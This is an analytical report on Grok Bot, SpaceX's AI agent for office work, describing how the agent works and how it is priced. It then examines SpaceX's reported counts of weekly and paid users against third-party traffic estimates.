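# Grok Bot's first 400,000 users: what SpaceX reported and what the evidence shows

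## What Grok Bot is, how it works and how it is sold

In September 2026, SpaceX said at an event in London that more than 400,000 people were using Grok Bot, its artificial-intelligence (AI) agent for office work. The company had launched it about a month earlier, on 11 August, as a beta, a version that customers can use while its makers are still finishing it.

SpaceX, a rocket and satellite company, acquired most of its AI business by buying two other companies. The first was xAI, which Elon Musk started in 2023 to compete with OpenAI. It made Grok, a family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, according to the list of announcements published by xAI's successor, now called SpaceXSI (2026). The second company was Cursor, whose code editor lets programmers write software with AI models. SpaceX and Cursor were releasing models together by July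 2026, when Peers, in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, described Cursor as a "soon-to-be subsidiary". Cursor joined SpaceX's AI division on 14 August, three days after Grok Bot's launch.

That division has changed its name twice. It was SpaceXAI when Grok Bot came out, and in early October Musk announced that it would become SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence, as Smith explained in *One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X* (2026). The newest name now also appears on older announcements, so the name on a SpaceX page doesn't reliably show when the page was published.

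Grok Bot and Grok are separate products with easily confused names, and each has its own app. Grok is a chatbot and is much older. Grok Bot is an agent, and much of its underlying technology (sign-in, privacy settings and, on older plans, usage metering) comes from Cursor.

### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot replies to messages. Someone who asks one about an unpaid invoice may get a good explanation or a draft email, but still has to open the accounting system and do the work themselves.

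An agent uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. It runs the same kind of language model that powers a chatbot, but in a loop. The model receives the goal and a record of the current state, such as the text of a web page or the output of a command. It then produces the next action, such as clicking a button or opening a file. Ordinary software performs the action and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or a person has to step in.

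Grok Bot's distinguishing feature is persistence. SpaceXAI's *Release Notes* define it as "Durable AI teammates that work on a persistent cloud computer", where "persistent" means that files and logins stay in place between jobs. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) argues that chat sessions suit questions but not continuing jobs, because a session ends when the conversation stops and people rarely go back to old ones. The app's sidebar therefore lists Bots where a chatbot's would list past conversations, and each Bot has a name, a role and a stored memory of earlier work.

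### One job, step by step

Processing invoices is one of SpaceX's examples of work for Grok Bot. In the launch post, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), an operations Bot handles invoices that arrive in a Gmail inbox. SpaceXAI's later product page, *Meet Grok Bot*, shows two Bots dividing the same kind of work. Together, the company's descriptions explain most of how such a job would run.

To use Grok Bot, the user opens the app on a computer or phone, creates a Bot, and types a request much as they would to a colleague. For example, they might ask it to look for supplier invoices in the inbox, check each against its purchase order, and enter the ones that match in the accounting system. SpaceXAI contrasts this with tools that require the user to build a workflow first.

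The Bot then works on a computer in a data centre, with a web browser, file storage and a terminal for typed commands, so the job continues after the user closes their laptop. SpaceX has been inconsistent about whether each Bot has its own computer. The product page says it does, while the launch post says the Bots share one. Cursor's *Introducing Grok Bot*, a post on the company's user forum, is the most specific. It says the computer belongs to the user's account, and that users should treat any login or file on it as available to all their Bots. If that is right, a Bot created to plan travel can in principle reach an accounting system that the user logged in to for another Bot.

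A Bot starts with no access and can reach only the accounts that the user signs it in to, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026). The user opens the Bot's screen, takes control, logs in to Gmail and the accounting system, and hands control back. The browser session persists, so one login is normally enough. The designers tried several layouts for this screen and found that more prominent ones encouraged people to sit and supervise. In the version they chose, an icon turns purple while the computer is active, and users can follow the work in a side panel or take over in full-screen mode.

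Many online services offer an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data or actions from another. Grok Bot can often connect to these services through a plugin. Many supplier portals and older business systems have no API, so the Bot uses their web pages instead, reading the screen, clicking and filling in fields. The Next Web's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot as the agent race moves to office work* identified this as the product's selling point. Using web pages considerably widens the range of jobs the Bot can do, but it gives up some control. An administrator can often restrict an API connection to, say, reading invoices, while a logged-in browser can usually do whatever the employee can do.

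In the product page's example, one Bot passes three invoices to a second Bot, which checks them against the purchase orders. Two match, and the second Bot flags the third for a human employee. A human is supposed to give approval at such points. Digital Matters' *What Is Grok Bot?* (2026) describes Bots as stopping before they send, publish, pay or delete anything. For an email, the user sees a card in the chat with the draft and buttons to send or discard it.

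This rule seems to be firmer for some jobs than for others. SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026) describes one Bot that buys a web domain and another that handles all routine refunds within the user's policy, which suggests that a standing instruction can replace approval of each payment. The product page says only that sensitive actions "can go through" a check called Auto Review before they run. In the launch post, a member of SpaceX's sales staff praises a Bot that does a job "without me verifying and reviewing". Grok Bot's users may therefore include both people who read every draft and people who have not looked at the output for a week.

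The last step is to save the job as a routine. The user can do the task once while the Bot follows along, correct its first attempts, and then leave it to repeat the steps. Copes's *A deep dive into Grok Bot* describes the usual progression from a single task to a reusable skill, and then to running that skill on a schedule. Routines can run at a fixed time, every 30 minutes, or in response to an event such as a new message in a Slack channel or a change to a support ticket. For example, an invoice routine might run unattended every weekday at nine.

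### Several Bots at once

An account can hold roughly 50 Bots, and a group chat can hold up to six. Tools and skills belong to the account, since many Bots may need to browse the web or send email, while each Bot has its own memory and routines. The designers argued that a finance Bot may need years of financial records and a legal Bot the history of a dispute, and that one large shared memory would make it harder to give each Bot the relevant part.

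Some early users had one Bot, the "Chief of Staff", coordinate several specialist Bots. They gave it one instruction, and it messaged the others and reported back. The designers had considered dashboards, assignment boards and explicit controls for handing work over, but dropped them because each gave the user more coordinating to do. One person can easily have ten Bots, so any count of Bots in SpaceX's figures does not show how many people use them.

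SpaceXSI added sharing on 28 September with *Team Bots* (2026), which lets a whole team use the same Bot in the app or in Slack, the workplace messaging service. The team gives the Bot files, plugins and credentials, and the Bot keeps separate memories and private conversations for each person.

Version 1.0 took the product out of beta. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) is dated 2 November, but TMTPost's *Grok Bot大升级，AI同事开始抢活干*, a Chinese technology press report from 12 November, says the version was released that morning. Both dates are well after the London announcement. The new version added shared Bots to Microsoft Teams and video calls, where a Bot can listen, post in the meeting's chat and follow up afterwards. Bots can now also look for unfinished tasks and offer to take them on without being asked. SpaceXSI reported that Bots had become faster and more reliable in the browser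 and at writing documents and presentations, and that they needed fewer resources for each task.

### Which model does the work

Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* noted that SpaceX did not seem to have disclosed at launch which AI models Grok Bot used. SpaceX's own models were the natural candidates. The company released Grok 4.6, which it built particularly for long-running agents, the day after the launch.

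On 7 October Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would use "the best back end model for any given task". He named three outside products: Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5, the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno. His statement was about SpaceX in general, but Constantin (2026), in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, reported it as a statement about Grok Bot, which until then had run only on SpaceX's own models.

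The general technique is model routing, in which software classifies each request or each step of a job and sends it to the model likely to do best. In the invoice example, reading the email and operating the browser are language-model tasks that either Grok or Claude could do. Midjourney or Suno would be used only if the user wanted an image or music. Musk did not say which tasks would go to which model, so it is hard to know how much of Grok Bot's work now runs on Grok.

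Someone who uses Grok Bot after early October may not be using SpaceX's models, so the product's growth is weak evidence about the quality of those models. SpaceX also has to pay for outside models, which affects what it earns from each user. Anthropic was already a business partner as well as a competitor, since SpaceX had agreed in May to give it access to Colossus 1, one of SpaceX's AI data centres.

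### How SpaceX built it

The fullest account of Grok Bot's development comes from Roman Ugarte, who helped to start and build it, in *How we built Grok Bot in a month*, a September 2026 interview with Lenny's Newsletter. Ugarte had earlier led growth at Cursor while the company went from 15 people to more than 1,000. He says a small, isolated team went from the first line of code to a working internal product in four weeks and launched it publicly three weeks later. Counting back from the 11 August launch, that puts the start in late June, before Cursor had formally joined SpaceX. The "month" in the title covers only the internal version.

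Ugarte's team built the agent from scratch rather than as a feature of Cursor's editor. SpaceXAI says the internal prototype "took off across the company", with staff creating Bots for sales, marketing, office operations and bug fixes. The division later rebuilt its customer support around the product. SpaceX was therefore a heavy user of Grok Bot both before and after launch, and the testimonials in the launch post appear to come from its employees.

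The team also personally onboarded nearly 300 of the first users, a sensible way to find out what confuses people. The next few hundred thousand could not have had the same help, so the experience of those early users may not be typical. The account comes from an insider, and the newsletter discloses that its author may be an investor in the companies it discusses. The timetable is plausible enough, since the team could draw on Cursor's existing accounts and billing.

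### Plans and prices

SpaceX sells Grok Bot only as part of wider plans, which include a weekly usage allowance, according to *Plans and billing*, Cursor's help page for the product. At first those plans belonged to two families, SuperGrok for the chatbot and Cursor for the code editor. A third, The X Subscription, launched in October and combines the two with the paid tier of the social network X.

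At launch, only the most expensive plans gave access to Grok Bot. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Bot is live* (2026), an outside log of changes to the company's website, listed Cursor Ultra at $200 a month and the Premium version of Cursor Teams at $120 a seat. SuperGrok Heavy cost $300 a month when xAI introduced it in July 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *Grok 4 just revealed a $300 a month plan*.

SpaceX then widened access in two steps within a week, which are easy to confuse because both announcements had the same headline. The first, on 21 August, added SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and the standard Cursor Teams plan. Cursor Pro, the cheapest paid individual plan, was still excluded, as Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Help* (2026) confirms from that day's help pages. In SpaceXSI's current list, the announcement is dated 26 August and now covers Cursor Pro and ordinary SuperGrok, which cost $30 a month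 in July according to the price list in Amplifying's *grok build*. In fifteen days, the lowest price for access had fallen from $120 a month to $30 or less.

On 3 September SpaceX opened Grok Bot to its large corporate customers, free for two weeks. They could invite their whole organisation, including people they had not bought seats for. The offer ran until about 17 September, overlapping with the period when SpaceX was preparing and presenting its figure of 400,000 users.

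SpaceXSI then announced a subscription bundle on 12 October in *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026), and Moon (2026) confirmed in *X bundles Premium, Grok and Cursor under a single monthly subscription* that it included Grok Bot. The $30 Premium tier is the cheapest that includes Grok Bot; the $8 Plus tier covers only Grok and Cursor. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *X Launches Unified Subscription Bundling Grok, Cursor and Premium* that, according to SpaceX, Premium's benefits previously cost about $90 when bought separately. Existing subscribers could switch or keep their old plans.

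| Date (2026) | Who gained access | Monthly price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August | SuperGrok Heavy | $300 (price at the plan's introduction in 2025) | SpaceXAI; Tom's Guide |
| 11 August | Cursor Ultra; Cursor Teams Premium | $200; $120 a seat | SpaceXAI; Tech Dev Notes |
| 21 August | SuperGrok Plus; Cursor Pro+; Cursor Teams Standard | SuperGrok Plus sits between SuperGrok ($30) and Heavy ($300) | SpaceXAI; Tech Dev Notes |
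| 26 August | SuperGrok; Cursor Pro | $30 for SuperGrok (July price) | SpaceXSI; Amplifying |
| 3 September | Grok and Cursor Enterprise customers, with colleagues who had no seat | Free for two weeks | SpaceXAI |
| 12 October | The X Subscription: Premium, Super and Ultra | $30; $100; $200 | SpaceXSI; SpaceXSI |

Subscribers to X Premium+, which cost $40 a month in July, can also use Grok Bot by linking that subscription to a Cursor account. New users can take a free trial, which gives them credit for a certain amount of agent work within seven days and never turns into a paid plan. An introductory offer in Apple's App Store, however, becomes a paid subscription unless the user cancels.

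Many of the people who tried Grok Bot in its first month therefore probably bought nothing new to do so. A programmer who already had Cursor Pro in July could open the agent on 26 August at no extra charge. This is an ordinary way to launch a product, and it gave SpaceX a large pool of likely users from the start. But it makes a rise in users much weaker evidence of demand than it would be for a product with its own price.

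### What counts as a user

Companies can mean several things by "users". *Weekly active users* are the people who used a product at least once in a given week, and *daily active users* are those who used it at least once on a given day. If 100 people open an app only on Monday and another 100 only on Tuesday, the app has 100 daily users on each of those days and 200 weekly users. When the daily figure is close to the weekly one, most people come back nearly every day. Companies may also count everyone who has ever tried the product, a total that can't fall even if most of those people have stopped using it.

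These definitions come from websites and phone apps, where using a product means opening it. What counts as using Grok Bot is less clear. A routine may process invoices every morning for a user who has not opened the app in two weeks, and someone who asks a shared Bot a question in Slack may not have the Grok Bot app. A company could reasonably count either person as active or leave them out. Because SpaceX designed Grok Bot to need less and less attention, that choice could change the total considerably. The Slack case affects only figures from late September onwards, because Team Bots did not exist before then.

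The term *paid users* needs the most care. In October SpaceX began to use the phrase "paid weekly users". Grok Bot has no subscription of its own, so these users must be paying for one of the wider plans, apart from any extra agent work they buy beyond their allowance. The phrase would naturally cover a programmer who subscribes to use Cursor's editor and gave a Bot one small task that week. It could also cover an employee whose employer bought the seat. It should exclude people on the free trial and guests of corporate customers during the free fortnight in September, though both groups could appear in a plain count of users.

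## SpaceX's own user figures

SpaceX has given two counts of Grok Bot's users, about 418,000 a week as of 14 September and 800,000 "paid weekly users" in early October. Musk has also remarked several times on how fast the product is growing. Press reports of the two counts don't define a user or break the totals down by plan, so the best way to interpret the numbers is to compare them with each other and with what SpaceX was offering at the time, and to whom.

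### The London presentation

SpaceX's figure of about 418,000 weekly Grok Bot users reached the press on 22 and 23 September. *بعد شهر من إطلاقه.. وكيل الذكاء الاصطناعي «جروك بوت» يتجاوز 400 ألف* (2026), a report by the Emirates news agency WAM that appeared in الإمارات اليوم, says the figure came from a SpaceX presentation at an event in London. It covered the middle of September and was 14% higher than the week before. The report doesn't name the event or the speaker. WAM filed it from Washington, so its reporter was probably working from someone else's account.

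That account may have been Bloomberg's. 董's *个人Agent入口大战升级！Grok Bot周活激增、Muse登顶App Store，OpenAI最快本周迎战*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, cites a Bloomberg story of 22 September for the same count of 418,000. It gives an exact date, 14 September, calls the people "weekly active users", and reports a different growth rate, 24%.

The date is 34 days after launch, so the headlines' "within a month" is only slightly rounded. The word "users" is more misleading, because it suggests a running total of everyone who has tried the product. The headline figure is a weekly count, which excludes anyone who tried Grok Bot in August and then stopped using it.

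SpaceX chose to report its 418,000 weekly users rather than the total number of people who had tried the product. The total was almost certainly higher, and must have been at least 418,000, but the weekly figure is more informative. It still sets a low bar, because it counts someone who asked one Bot a single question that week the same as someone who runs ten Bots all day.

### One week, two growth rates

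The two growth rates imply different gains in weekly users. If the weekly count rose 14%, Grok Bot had about 367,000 weekly users the week before and gained about 51,000. If it rose 24%, Grok Bot had about 337,000 and gained about 81,000.

The gap widens with time because growth compounds. At a steady weekly growth rate *g*, a user count doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) weeks, which is 5.3 weeks at 14% and 3.2 weeks at 24%. After three months, a product would have about five and a half times as many users as it started with at the slower rate, and about sixteen times as many at the faster rate.

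The two secondhand reports differ by one digit, which suggests that somebody miscopied it. The 24% figure is slightly better sourced, since 董 named a source and gave an exact date, and it also fits SpaceX's October figure better, as the arithmetic below shows. It is the more likely of the two, but not by enough to rely on.

Even the correct rate would be a poor guide to the following months, because this was an unusual week. SpaceX's free fortnight for large corporate customers had begun on Thursday 3 September, and GadgetBond's *Grok Bot is now available for enterprise customers* (2026) covered the offer the next day. If the 418,000 covers the seven days up to the date of the count, Monday 14 September, the week before ended on Labor Day, a US public holiday, and included only two working days of the offer. The count would cover the offer's first full working week.

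Large companies could invite their whole staff, so relatively few of them could have supplied most of a gain of 51,000 or 81,000 people. Nobody outside SpaceX knows whether they did. A sceptic would still want to see the same growth rate in a week that did not follow a holiday or include a free offer.

### What Musk and Shotwell added

Musk told China Media Group, the Chinese state broadcaster, that Grok Bot's user base was growing by about 100% a month, PCWPlus' *Elon Musk elismerte, hogy a Grok évekkel le van maradva az Anthropictól* reported on 28 September. That is roughly 18% a week, between the two rates for mid-September. The Hungarian magazine noted that SpaceX had published no detailed user data to support the claim, and advised readers to treat it as Musk's own. Musk did not praise all of the company's products in the interview, and rated SpaceX's Grok 4.7 model below Anthropic's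 Claude Opus 5.5.

Musk has also made a broader claim about Grok Bot's growth several times. He wrote on X that its usage was growing faster than that of any product the company had seen. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes him calling it "the fastest growth of a product that I've ever seen" on SpaceX's earnings call on 20 October.

Musk's claim is hard to test because he didn't say what was growing fastest. The post on X was about usage, which can rise without new users if existing users give their Bots more to do. If Musk meant percentage growth in users, almost any successful product has a high rate in its first weeks because it starts with almost no users. If he meant the number of new users, the claim is probably wrong, because Meta's free assistant, Muse, attracted 10 million users in about six weeks that same autumn.

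On the same call, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told analysts that Grok Bot had reached 800,000 paid weekly users earlier in October, double the number in September. She said businesses were "the fastest-growing category" and were using it for IT, sales, marketing and engineering. 凤凰网's *连续16天增长创纪录* (2026) dates the 800,000 to the beginning of October and describes it as more than double the figure a month earlier.

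The October count deserves somewhat more trust than the London one. SpaceX's shares trade publicly, and executives who knowingly mislead investors on an earnings call can face legal action. That is a reason to think the 800,000 figure comes from SpaceX's records. But legal risk is no substitute for an audit, and SpaceX could still be using a generous definition of "user".

Shotwell's "fastest-growing" remark doesn't show that businesses make up most of the users, because a small category can easily grow faster than a large one. Some of that growth may also have come from companies that started paying when the free fortnight ended, around 17 September. Their employees would then have been new paid users in October, although they were already using Grok Bot.

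The 800,000 figure seems to be SpaceX's latest count. 凤凰网 still used it on 31 October, as did Osmonbekov on 3 November. The daily figures that circulated in late October, for example in 东方财富网's *Grok Bot用户连续16天增长！马斯克强调增长速度前所未见* (2026), are outside estimates, mainly from the web-analytics firm Similarweb.

### From 418,000 to 800,000

If both counts are accurate, weekly users grew by a factor of 1.91. The second count is dated only to "early October", so the weekly growth rate is uncertain. Growth from 14 September would have averaged about 31% a week if the second count was taken on 1 October, 24% if it was taken on 5 October, and 18% if it was taken on 12 October.

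The calculation also works in reverse, using each reported growth rate to find when 418,000 would have become 800,000.

| Weekly growth | Where the rate comes from | Growth over 30 days | Date of reaching 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | WAM's account of the London presentation | 75% | About 19 October |
| 18% | Musk's "100% a month" | 100% | About 12 October |
| 24% | Bloomberg, as cited by 董 | 151% | About 5 October |

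At 14% a week, Grok Bot would not have reached 800,000 until the day before the earnings call, which is too late for a figure from early October. Either growth sped up after the middle of September or the 14% was wrong. Musk's rate is a little slow, but close enough for a round number given in an interview. The 24% rate fits almost exactly, which is the main reason to prefer it, although a match between two loosely defined numbers could be a coincidence.

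All of this assumes that SpaceX counted the same kind of people both times, but it may not have. Neither report of the September figure uses the word "paid", so that figure could include trial users and corporate guests, whom Shotwell's October figure should exclude.

If so, the number of paying users grew faster than the arithmetic suggests. For illustration, if a fifth of the 418,000 weren't paying, the September figure to compare with 800,000 would be about 334,000. Weekly growth would then be 34% over three weeks or 24% over four.

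Shotwell's 800,000 is slightly less than double the London figure of 418,000. If "more than double" is literally correct, Shotwell was comparing it with a September number below 400,000. That could have been the number of paying users within the 418,000, or a count from earlier in September, since 800,000 is 2.2 to 2.4 times either estimate for the week before the London figure. Shotwell may also have just been rounding.

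A product change between the two counts could have the opposite effect. SpaceX introduced shared Bots for teams on 28 September. If SpaceX counted people who only asked a colleague's Bot a question in Slack, some of the growth came from a new and very light kind of use.

The X Subscription bundle probably had little or no effect on the user figure, because SpaceX launched it on 12 October, after the most likely dates for the count.

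The number of weekly Grok Bot users probably nearly doubled in three or four weeks. The exact growth rate is much less certain, and so is the rate for paying users alone.

### How much of the count is demand

How well the count reflects demand depends largely on how many users already had a plan when SpaceX added Grok Bot to it. GadgetBond's *Grok Bot is here for more subscribers* (2026) reported one such addition on 22 August. SpaceXSI (2026) advertised the bundling in an account of its own customer support operation, telling readers that the cost of using Grok Bot is "already included in your plan".

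In June, two months before the launch, Fortune (2026) put the number of SuperGrok subscribers at 1.9 million, out of 117 million people who used Grok. The London count equals 22% of those subscribers, and the October count 42%. Cursor's paying customers were existing subscribers too. SpaceX could therefore have reached both figures without selling a new subscription.

That almost certainly isn't what happened. SpaceX advertised Grok Bot heavily on social media, YouTube and podcasts, as 董 noted, and some people must have subscribed to get it. But the counts don't show whether those people were 5% of users or 50%.

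Vineet Kumar, a Purdue University professor who studies products with free and paid versions, told Fortune before Grok Bot existed that a more generous free offer brings in more users, but that an overly generous one gives them less reason to upgrade. Grok Bot isn't free, but people who already pay for Cursor can try it at no extra cost, so they will probably behave much like users of a free product.

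However, Musk has stressed that Grok Bot has no free tier and that everyone except trial users pays, as 凤凰网 reported. In June, more than 98% of the people who used Grok did not subscribe to SuperGrok. Non-subscribers could easily make up most of a free chatbot's user count, but very few can be among the 800,000. Each person in the October figure opened or ran a Bot that week and should have a paid plan or an employer with one. Eight hundred thousand such users are worth much more to a company than the same number of free users.

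But those plans also cover other products, and people buy them for different reasons. Consider three people who might appear in the October count:

- A programmer has paid for Cursor since last year and gave a Bot one small job out of curiosity.
- A SuperGrok subscriber was about to cancel, and stayed because of Grok Bot.
- The owner of a small shop had never bought anything from SpaceX before, and subscribed so that a Bot could handle the invoices.

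SpaceX earns extra money from users who move to a more expensive plan or buy extra agent work when their allowance runs out, but not from those who simply use Grok Bot on a plan they already had. Its user count combines all three groups. To separate them, SpaceX would have to publish how many of its weekly users already had a qualifying plan on 11 August, how many have since moved to a more expensive one, and how many buy extra agent work.

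Musk's exception for trial users also matters more for September than for October, because the two free weeks for corporate customers were effectively a trial.

SpaceX has released one other number that bears on growth. Tickets to its combined support team, which handles both Cursor's customers and its own, have risen by 175%, according to SpaceXSI. That is consistent with a rapid increase in customers, but the team had also taken on a much broader range of products, and products in beta tend to generate questions. The rise is therefore weak evidence of growth, which the weekly counts already make likely.

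### What a retention figure would add

Retention is the share of a product's new users who are still using it some weeks later. Companies usually measure it by following a cohort, the group of people who started in the same week. For example, if 1,000 people first used Grok Bot in the last week of August and 400 of them used it in the last week of September, that cohort's four-week retention is 40%.

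A weekly count can't show how many users come back, because new arrivals replace the people who leave. In the faster version of the September growth, the count rose from 337,000 to 418,000. That rise would look the same whether 90% of the first week's users came back and about 115,000 others joined them, or only half came back and about 250,000 others did.

At 250,000 newcomers a week, SpaceX would exhaust a pool the size of its 1.9 million SuperGrok subscribers in less than eight weeks. It would then have to find new users elsewhere, and the weekly count could start falling even if the product hadn't changed. If 90% of users returned each week instead, SpaceX would need far fewer newcomers to keep the count growing.

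At most 418,000 of the 800,000 users in the October figure can have been among September's weekly users. The other 382,000 or more, almost half, had not used Grok Bot in the week of the London count. Most of them were probably new, so their habits were at most a few weeks old.

SpaceX could hardly have given a useful retention figure in London. By 14 September, it could have followed users for four weeks only if they had started by 17 August, when Grok Bot was still limited to the most expensive plans. Some of them had also received personal help from the team that built it. These early users were likely to stay longer than the people who came later through a $30 plan.

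Musk came closest to the subject on the October call, when he said: "We're seeing users use it more per week, not use it less." This is encouraging if it describes the same people over time. But Musk gave no number, and an average across each week's active users can also rise because light users leave. If half of 100 users give their Bots two jobs a week and the other half give them twenty, the average is eleven. If all the light users then leave, the average rises to twenty, although nobody is using their Bot more than before.

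Unattended routines would make even a proper retention figure hard to interpret. If SpaceX counts each run as activity, someone who stopped reading the results a month ago is still recorded as a retained user, and possibly a heavy one. Subscription renewals wouldn't reveal this, because a programmer who has lost interest in Grok Bot may keep paying for Cursor for years. A convincing retention figure would count only people who had done something themselves that week, such as giving a Bot a new job, approving a draft or opening a finished document.

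SpaceX now has the data to produce one. By 18 November, it had twelve weeks of data on the people who gained access through the cheaper plans on 26 August.

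## Outside estimates and surveys of use

Outside firms have less reason than SpaceX to exaggerate Grok Bot's popularity, but they can't see the company's records. They have to infer use from app downloads, website visits, survey answers and payments.

### How outsiders estimate use

Similarweb, the web-analytics firm behind some of the Grok Bot estimates, relies partly on panels. A panel is a group of people whose online activity a research firm can observe, often because they have installed software that records it. The firm counts how many panel members used a product on a given day, scales that number up to the whole population, and corrects for differences between the panel and that population. In a study of Twitter covering mid-2021 to mid-2022, Similarweb used a machine-learning model to estimate Twitter's daily US users from panel records. The panel records covered people's activity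 across the internet as well as on Twitter, which made it easier to distinguish people from automated accounts.

The method works best for very large products. If a panel included one in every thousand of a product's users, it would have 100,000 users of a product with 100 million daily users, but only about 155 users of one with 155,000. Chance alone could easily move the estimate for the smaller product by 15% in either direction, even if the panel represented the population perfectly. The panel probably doesn't, and one with too few programmers would undercount a product that first spread among Cursor's customers.

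Apptopia, Sensor Tower and AppMagic, which specialise in phone apps, can also use the app stores' rankings. Apple and Google rank the most downloaded apps but don't give exact numbers. If some developers share their download figures with a firm, it can estimate how many downloads it takes to reach each position and apply that to other apps. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since many people install an app and never open it again.

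Website data can be more detailed. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reported that six-month retention among new users of Claude's website had risen from 25% to 45%. A similar outside estimate would be useful for Grok Bot, although a six-month figure can't exist before February 2027. Website data also leave out use through Claude's API, which brings in about 45% of Anthropic's revenue.

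Outside estimates miss more kinds of use for Grok Bot than for most products. Hall (2026) reported in *Grok Bot is an all-new iPhone and Mac app* that it launched as an app for the iPhone and the Mac. A phone panel can detect someone opening the iPhone app. The Mac app is harder to track because SpaceX offers it on its own download page, and app-store rankings don't include those copies. Someone who asks a shared Bot a question in Slack looks like any other Slack user. The Bots in SpaceX's support team sign in to Plain, which manages customer tickets, and Linear, which tracks software problems. SpaceXSI at first limited them to writing internal notes there, and an employee who reads those notes is using a Bot's work without opening Grok Bot.

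A Bot browses on a computer in a data centre, so an unattended routine leaves no trace on its owner's phone or laptop. If SpaceX counts that owner as active and a panel firm doesn't, the panel firm's lower number is closer to how many people are attending to their Bots.

### The daily estimates for Grok Bot

The estimates that circulated in late October are for daily users. They start below 100,000 in early September, reach about 155,000 on 20 September and pass 600,000 on 26 October.

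The three estimates reached most readers third-hand. 凤凰网 carried an article by the Chinese technology site IT Home, which summarised the previous day's post on TIKR, an investor site. The IT Home article credits the numbers to "Similarweb and other" third-party data and to market reports, without naming a Similarweb publication or saying which countries and devices the estimates cover. 东方财富网 gives the early September and 26 October figures but attributes them only to unnamed reports. The three numbers may therefore not all come from Similarweb, and they may not all have been calculated the same way.

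| Date (2026) | Users | What the number counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | Under 100,000 | Daily users | Similarweb and others, via 凤凰网 |
| 14 September | 418,000 | Weekly users | SpaceX |
| 20 September | About 155,000 | Daily users | Similarweb and others, via 凤凰网 |
| Early October | 800,000 | Paid weekly users | SpaceX |
| 26 October | Over 600,000 | Daily users | Similarweb and others, via 凤凰网 |

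The dates and multiples in 凤凰网's article don't agree. It describes growth from 155,000 on 20 September as nearly a tripling in less than a month, but 600,000 is 3.9 times 155,000, and the dates are 36 days apart. It also reports a more than sixfold rise in the "less than two months" since launch. Grok Bot had been out for 76 days by 26 October, so that multiple only makes sense if the comparison starts in early September.

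The claim of a tripling may be left over from an older version of the text. At a steady rate of growth between the two dates, Grok Bot would have had about 440,000 daily users on 18 October, nearly three times the September figure from 28 days earlier. Someone could have updated the total and forgotten to update the comparison. That wouldn't make the estimates wrong.

Taken at face value, the two dated estimates imply growth of about 30% a week, near the top of the 18% to 31% range implied by SpaceX's two counts. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the "market reports" behind the estimates could include SpaceX's own announcements.

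The days of the week could also distort the growth rate, because 20 September was a Sunday and 26 October a Monday. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) uses data from Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company, and finds that businesses' AI use is steady from Monday to Friday and falls sharply at the weekend. If Grok Bot's use on a Sunday were 30% below its weekday level, the weekday equivalent of the September figure would be about 221,000, and weekly growth would drop from 30% to 21%.

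However, 凤凰网 also reported that daily users had risen for 16 days in a row, the longest run since launch. Any 16-day run includes at least four weekend days, when an office product should usually lose users. An unbroken rise is much easier to explain if the numbers are averages over the previous week or longer, as analytics firms often publish, because averaging smooths out weekend dips. The other possibility is that many people use Grok Bot at home.

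If the run ended on 26 October, it began around the 11th, a day before SpaceX launched The X Subscription. The bundle may have brought in many of the later users.

### Daily users as a share of weekly users

Dividing daily users by weekly users is a common way to estimate how often people use a product. Averaged over a week, the ratio equals the average number of days each user was active, divided by seven. If everyone used the product on only one day that week, the ratio would be one-seventh, or 14%. A work tool that all its users opened every weekday and never at the weekend would have a ratio of five-sevenths, or 71%.

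Grok Bot's 155,000 daily users were 37% of its 418,000 weekly users, which means the average weekly user was active about 2.6 days a week. That would be a respectable result for a month-old product, since it would mean people were doing more than trying it once. The average could still hide large differences between users. It would also be about 2.6 if about a quarter of them were active every day and the rest on only one day.

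But the 37% combines a third-hand outside estimate with a company count from six days earlier. If the weekly count kept growing at 14% or 24%, the two rates reported from London, it would have reached between 468,000 and 503,000 by 20 September, which would make the ratio 31% to 33%.

But the true share was higher than this ratio if the outside firm missed people who used only the Mac app, or if 155,000 was the count for a single quiet Sunday. The two numbers may also measure different things, if SpaceX counted unattended routines. Two or three days a week is a reasonable guess for the average user in September, but the data can't rule out one and a half or four.

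The same calculation for October is plainly misleading. Dividing 600,000 daily users by 800,000 paid weekly users gives 75%, which is higher than the figure for a tool that everyone uses every weekday. This is probably because the weekly count was about three weeks old by 26 October and the number of weekly users had grown a lot since.

If daily users were still 31% to 37% of weekly users, as in September, 600,000 daily users would imply between 1.6 million and 1.9 million weekly users. Grok Bot would have had to grow by 27% to 34% a week to reach that from 800,000 on 5 October. This is possible, but SpaceX does not seem to have announced its millionth weekly user, which most companies would be quick to publicise. People may instead have started using their Bots on more days, as Musk's remark on the earnings call suggested, or the estimate of 600,000 may be too high. Daily and weekly counts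 from SpaceX for the same week would show which explanation is right.

### Demand for Grok before the agent

Surveys and app data from the first half of 2026 show demand for SpaceX's AI before Grok Bot existed. They cover the Grok chatbot, and most are unflattering.

In the largest survey, the research firm Recon Analytics questioned more than 260,000 US consumers and workers who use AI. IBTimes UK's *'OpenAI Is Coke, Grok Is RC Cola'* (2026) reported that 0.174% of them paid for Grok in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 0.173% a year earlier. More than 6% paid for ChatGPT, at least 34 times as many. The results first appeared in the Wall Street Journal, according to Gizmodo's *Grok Is a Flop, But It May Not Matter to Elon Musk*.

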